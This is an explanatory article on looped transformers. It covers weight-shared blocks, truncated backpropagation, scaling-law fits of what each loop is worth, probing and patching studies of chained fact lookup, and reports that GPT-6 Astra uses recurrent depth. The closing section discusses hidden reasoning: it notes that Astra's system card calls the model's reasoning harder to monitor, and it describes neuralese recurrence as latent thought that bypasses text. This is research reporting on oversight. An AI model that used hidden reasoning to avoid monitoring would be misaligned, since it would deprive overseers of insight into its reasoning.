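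where R is the block, s(0) is the prelude's output, and W is a matrix that merges the two vectors in the brackets into one. Each loop thus sees the original input again as well as the latest result. This turns out to matter a lot. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, tried passing on only the latest result, and training failed, with a loss of 7.40 compared with 2.79.

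In an ordinary network, "Texas" may appear only after the layers that store its capital. In a looped network, the next loop passes "Texas" through those layers again, without the model writing the word. Zhang and colleagues' repair worked for the same reason, since its upper layers shared the weights of lower ones.

However, information still moves only upwards. Written out in full, the looped network is a 20-layer transformer in which some layers share weights, so an ordinary 20-layer transformer can express everything the looped one can. Looping changes how many weights the network needs and what it learns easily. It adds serial depth only if the total number of layer applications goes up.

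### Loops over depth and loops over tokens

Each loop also has its own entries in the key-value cache, so the first loop on a later token can't read what the fourth loop computed for an earlier token. Results from deep loops still reach the first loop at the next position only through the token the model writes.

A different design removes that restriction by passing the vector at the top of one column to the bottom of the next. *AI 2027* called this "neuralese recurrence". Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes it as sending a finished thought, instead of text, back to the first layer for more processing. That description also fits loops over depth, but the two designs have very different training costs.

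With loops over depth, all the positions in a training text can still go through each loop in parallel. A text of 2,048 tokens with 20 layer applications therefore takes 20 sequential steps. If each token had to wait for the previous token's final vector, it would take 2,048 × 20 = 40,960. This is probably why most recent work has focused on loops over depth.

### Backpropagation through the loops

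A change to one shared weight affects the first loop, whose output affects the second, and so on to the answer. Backpropagation therefore works backwards through all the loops and adds up the gradient from each. This requires the activations from every loop, so the memory for storing the block's activations grows in proportion to the number of loops.

Truncated backpropagation saves memory and computation by sending gradients through only the last few loops. The earlier loops run forward without storing their activations. A backward run through the block takes about twice as much computation as a forward run. If a forward run is one unit, eight loops with full backpropagation require 8 + 2 × 8 = 24 units, compared with 8 + 2 × 2 = 12 if gradients pass through only the last two.

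This saving makes the gradient biased. The gradient includes the weights' effect on the answer through their last two uses, but omits their effect through the first six, which produce the input to those two. The early loops still change during training because they share weights with the later ones, but they get no direct training signal for their own part of the computation.

### What a loop is worth

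Schwethelm and colleagues measured how much an extra loop helps a language model predict text. They compared networks that all had 20 layer applications, using one, two, four or eight loops, and shortened the shared block as the number of loops rose. At equal width, the networks then cost almost the same to run but have different numbers of weights. The researchers trained 116 of them on educational web text, with six compute budgets from 4.64 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the largest budget, the best network of each type did as follows:

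| Loops | Layers in the shared block | Parameters at equal width | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | none shared | 100% | 2.311 |
| 2 | 8 | 61% | 2.340 |
| 4 | 4 | 41% | 2.362 |
| 8 | 2 | 31% | 2.403 |

At a fixed budget, then, more looping made predictions worse. To put a number on the value of a loop, they fitted all the runs to

L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

where N_once counts the parameters used once, N_rec those in the shared block, r the loops and D the training tokens. If φ were 1, running a block r times would be as good as having r separate blocks. If φ were 0, the repeats would add nothing. The fitted value is 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

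For example, an ordinary 20-layer model with a billion parameters has 50 million per layer. A four-loop version of the same width has eight distinct layers and about 410 million parameters, including the matrix that merges the vectors. Its four unshared layers count once, for 200 million. The four shared layers also have 200 million, but count 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 times, for about 380 million. The looped model therefore predicts text about as well as an ordinary 580-million-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens, but takes as much compute to train as the billion-parameter model.

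This gap seems to persist in larger training runs. A four-loop model trained with about 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment still trailed the ordinary one by 0.061, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 seen at smaller budgets.

The exponent depends on the design. Schwethelm and colleagues raised it to 0.65 with hyperconnections, which carry two parallel copies of the residual stream between loops and learn how to mix them. Two-loop models then matched or beat ordinary models at some budgets, though the ordinary models didn't have hyperconnections. Sending gradients through only half the loops lowered the exponent from 0.45 to 0.38 (both measured at the four smaller budgets). The loss still improved, because this saved enough computation to train on about 31% more tokens, which more than made up for each loop being less useful.

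### Why two trained loops do best

That result seems to favour truncation, but it takes the number of loops as given. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, varied the number of forward loops, T, and the number of loops that receive gradients, B, separately. They ran nearly 600 training runs, with up to 16 loops and models of 58 to 919 million parameters. In their fitted law, the shared block is worth

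g(T, B) = exp[c(1 − T^(−p) B^(−q))]

separate copies of itself, with c = 1.112, p = 0.237 and q = 1.022. Because q is much larger than p, training more of the loops helps more than running more of them. The formula gives these values, where the cost is measured in copies of the block that an ordinary model could train for the same computation:

| Loops run | Loops trained | Worth in copies | Cost in copies | Compute per effective parameter, whole model |
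|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.05 | 2.67 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 1.43 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.18 | 4.00 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.80 | 8.00 | 2.38 |

If a model must have eight loops, training only the last two is sensible, because it reaches the same loss with about a third less computation. But four fully trained loops use as much computation as eight loops with two trained, and they perform better. In direct comparisons at 17.2 billion tokens, four trained loops had the lower loss at all five model sizes, by 0.028 for the smallest and 0.009 for the largest.

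Two fully trained loops rank best among the looped settings because they give nearly the benefit of two separate copies of the layers for the same computation. Each further loop takes as much computation as before but adds less benefit. The ordinary model still ranks first when its size is unrestricted. In one comparison, though, a two-loop model with 344 million parameters used 8% more computation than the best ordinary model, which had 471 million, and reached a slightly lower loss.

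Running a block twice is worth 1.91 copies in Xiong and colleagues' fit but only 2^0.46 ≈ 1.38 in Schwethelm and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Schwethelm and colleagues kept the total depth at 20 layers, whereas looping made Xiong and colleagues' models deeper than their unlooped ones, which had only 8 to 16 layers. Part of the benefit Xiong and colleagues report in *Truncate or Not?* may therefore come from added depth that an ordinary model could also have had. The fitted formulas differ too, and Schwethelm and colleagues warn that exponents measured against different baselines aren't comparable.

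Looping is more attractive when memory limits the number of parameters. Extra computation can then go only into more loops or more training data, and under Xiong and colleagues' law, most of it should go into data. With ten times the computation, the best number of loops grows about 1.7-fold and the best number of training tokens about 5.8-fold.

The law also caps the block's value at e^1.112 ≈ 3 copies, however many loops the network runs. This cap is partly an assumption, since Xiong and colleagues chose a formula that levels off, though it made better predictions for held-out loop counts than one that keeps growing. The cap also applies only to the average loss on web text, where few tokens depend on a long calculation, so a task with 20 dependent steps might still benefit from more than a few loops.

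### Chains of stored facts

Chained facts test more directly whether a network uses the extra depth. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied networks that Harsh Kohli and colleagues had designed for this task, along with new copies trained the same way. Each network runs a four-layer block repeatedly. It learns 2,000 facts linking 200 invented entities through 10 relations, then answers questions that give a starting entity and a list of relations. The training loss covers only the final answer.

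Training used a curriculum that lengthened the chains by one hop whenever accuracy on the current length passed 95%. One released network always ran six loops and trained on chains of up to 13 hops. The other ran two to eight loops, chosen at random for each batch, and reached chains of 22 hops.

The looped network needed surprisingly little training data. Each chain length had 15,000 training questions, so reaching 22 hops took about 317,000 examples in total, including the single facts. In the smaller of Yao and colleagues' worlds, which is about the same size as this one, an ordinary network without a curriculum needed 80,000 questions for four hops alone, and each extra hop multiplied that number. Here, each extra hop added only another 15,000 questions. A plausible reason is that a looped network can reuse a lookup it has learned in the next loop, whereas an ordinary network has to learn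 it again at another depth. But the curriculum probably helped a lot too, and separating the two effects would require training an ordinary network on the same curriculum.

The network with a varying number of loops needed a lot of computation, taking more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops.

Massoli and colleagues trained probes to identify the bridge entities after each layer and loop. The entities became readable in the order of the chain, with later ones appearing in later loops. The six-loop network took four loops to reach 80% accuracy on 6-hop chains and six loops on 12-hop chains. On 20-hop chains, it usually failed to reach the final answer, but the earlier entities still became readable in order.

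To check that the network uses these entities, they patched the six-loop network on ten-hop chains. They took two questions with different starting entities but the same remaining relations. At the position of the latest entity the network had found, they replaced only the part of the vector that identifies the entity with the same part from the other question's run. If the network was following the chain step by step, it should then give the answer reached from the new entity. For patches at the second to fifth loops, it did so in 79% to 97% of cases, depending on the loop. Random changes of the same size produced that answer in only 10% to 21% of cases.

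In a control, the replacement came from a question that had reached the same entity through different relations. The network still gave the original answer in more than 99.5% of cases, so it represents an entity in much the same way whichever relations led to it. This is strong evidence that the loops carry out a chain of lookups, although all the patching used one trained network and artificial facts.

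The network also does more than one lookup per loop. After a patch, the next two entities usually changed within one more loop, and often the third did too. This is consistent with the network learning 13 hops in six loops, which is about two lookups per pass through the four-layer block.

### Running more loops than in training

If the block has learned a general lookup, running it more times should let the network solve longer chains. This barely worked for the networks trained on exactly six loops. On average, they reached 80% accuracy on chains of up to 15 hops with seven loops, and further loops didn't help. The networks trained on a varying number of loops kept improving. They had trained on chains of at most 19 or 22 hops, and with ten loops they solved 25-hop chains, the longest in the test.

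Looped language models haven't shown the same flexibility. Schwethelm and colleagues cite work on the Parcae model, whose loss stops improving at around the average number of loops used in training. ByteDance also reported no gains from running its Ouro model beyond its trained depth. So a developer can't yet train a language model with four loops and expect it to solve longer problems by running 40.

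### When a single fact becomes readable

A network can also spread an easy task over all the loops it has. Massoli and colleagues trained models with four or eight loops to memorize biographies of up to 100,000 invented people. They measured how much of a fact was readable after loop t as

M(t) = log₂ K − CE(t)

where K is the number of possible answers and CE(t) is the error, in bits, of a simple readout trained at that depth. With 200 possible birth cities, a perfect readout scores 7.64 bits and one that guesses evenly scores zero.

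Facts became readable gradually over the loops, and in later loops when the model had memorized more people. But the eight-loop models took nearly twice as many loops as the four-loop models to reach the same point on the same task. When the researchers instead scored the answer after every loop, with a separate normalization for each loop, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop in all eight configurations they tried.

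The extra loops were therefore unnecessary for recalling a single fact. Training only on the final answer does not reward the network for finishing early, and slow recall is a problem if a second lookup has to follow. Ordinary networks of equal total depth and width were even slower, reaching half of their final score 81% to 88% of the way through, compared with 23% to 65% for the looped ones.

### Reasoning and memorization

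Looping lets a network use its stored facts more times without increasing how many it can store. Massoli and colleagues' models memorized the same amount with one, four or eight loops. Compared with an unlooped network of the same depth, a looped one should therefore lose more accuracy on tests of knowledge than on tests of reasoning.

According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Saunshi and colleagues found in 2025 that looped and ordinary transformers of equal computational depth did about equally well on reasoning tasks, but that the looped ones did much worse on memorization. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result for arithmetic, where a shallow network looped several times nearly matched an ordinary one of the same total depth. Saunshi and colleagues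 also showed that a looped model can simulate m steps of a chain of thought with m loops, though this result concerns only what such a network can express.

Schwethelm and colleagues couldn't confirm that looping helps with reasoning. In their larger run, the ordinary model had its clearest lead on factual questions, and the two models were about equal on simple reasoning puzzles. But in their main experiment, differences on the puzzles and on mathematical word problems were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Models this small may be too weak at these tasks to show a difference. Xiong and colleagues measured only the loss, so their ranking of two loops ahead of four or eight might not hold for reasoning.

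Larger looped models appear to perform well for their parameter count, but this measure favors them because each loop adds computation without adding parameters. *Looped World Models* reports that Ouro is two to three times as parameter-efficient as ordinary models. HRM-Text, a looped model with one billion parameters, reportedly competes with open models of two to seven billion on reasoning benchmarks after about $1,500 of training. It was trained on a mixture of real and synthetic text, so its low cost may be due as much to the data as to the loops.

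### Whether frontier models loop

Developers have published looped language models with around three billion parameters, including Ouro. The evidence for looping in frontier models is a press report about GPT-6 Astra. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, The Information reported two days before the release that inside sources said the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping.

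Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the computation graphs of current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. This doesn't settle whether Astra loops, because a network can reach the same depth with repeated or separate layers. On 9 September, Raschka (2026) still described the claims about Astra's architecture as rumours in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

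If Pachocki's statement is accurate, a single pass through Astra is at most about twice as deep as one through GPT-4, whether or not any layers repeat. We learn more about hidden reasoning from that limit than we would have from a confirmation that Astra uses looping. According to Astra's system card, the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, but Raschka sees no evidence that looping is the cause. He thinks a stronger model writes less mainly because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.
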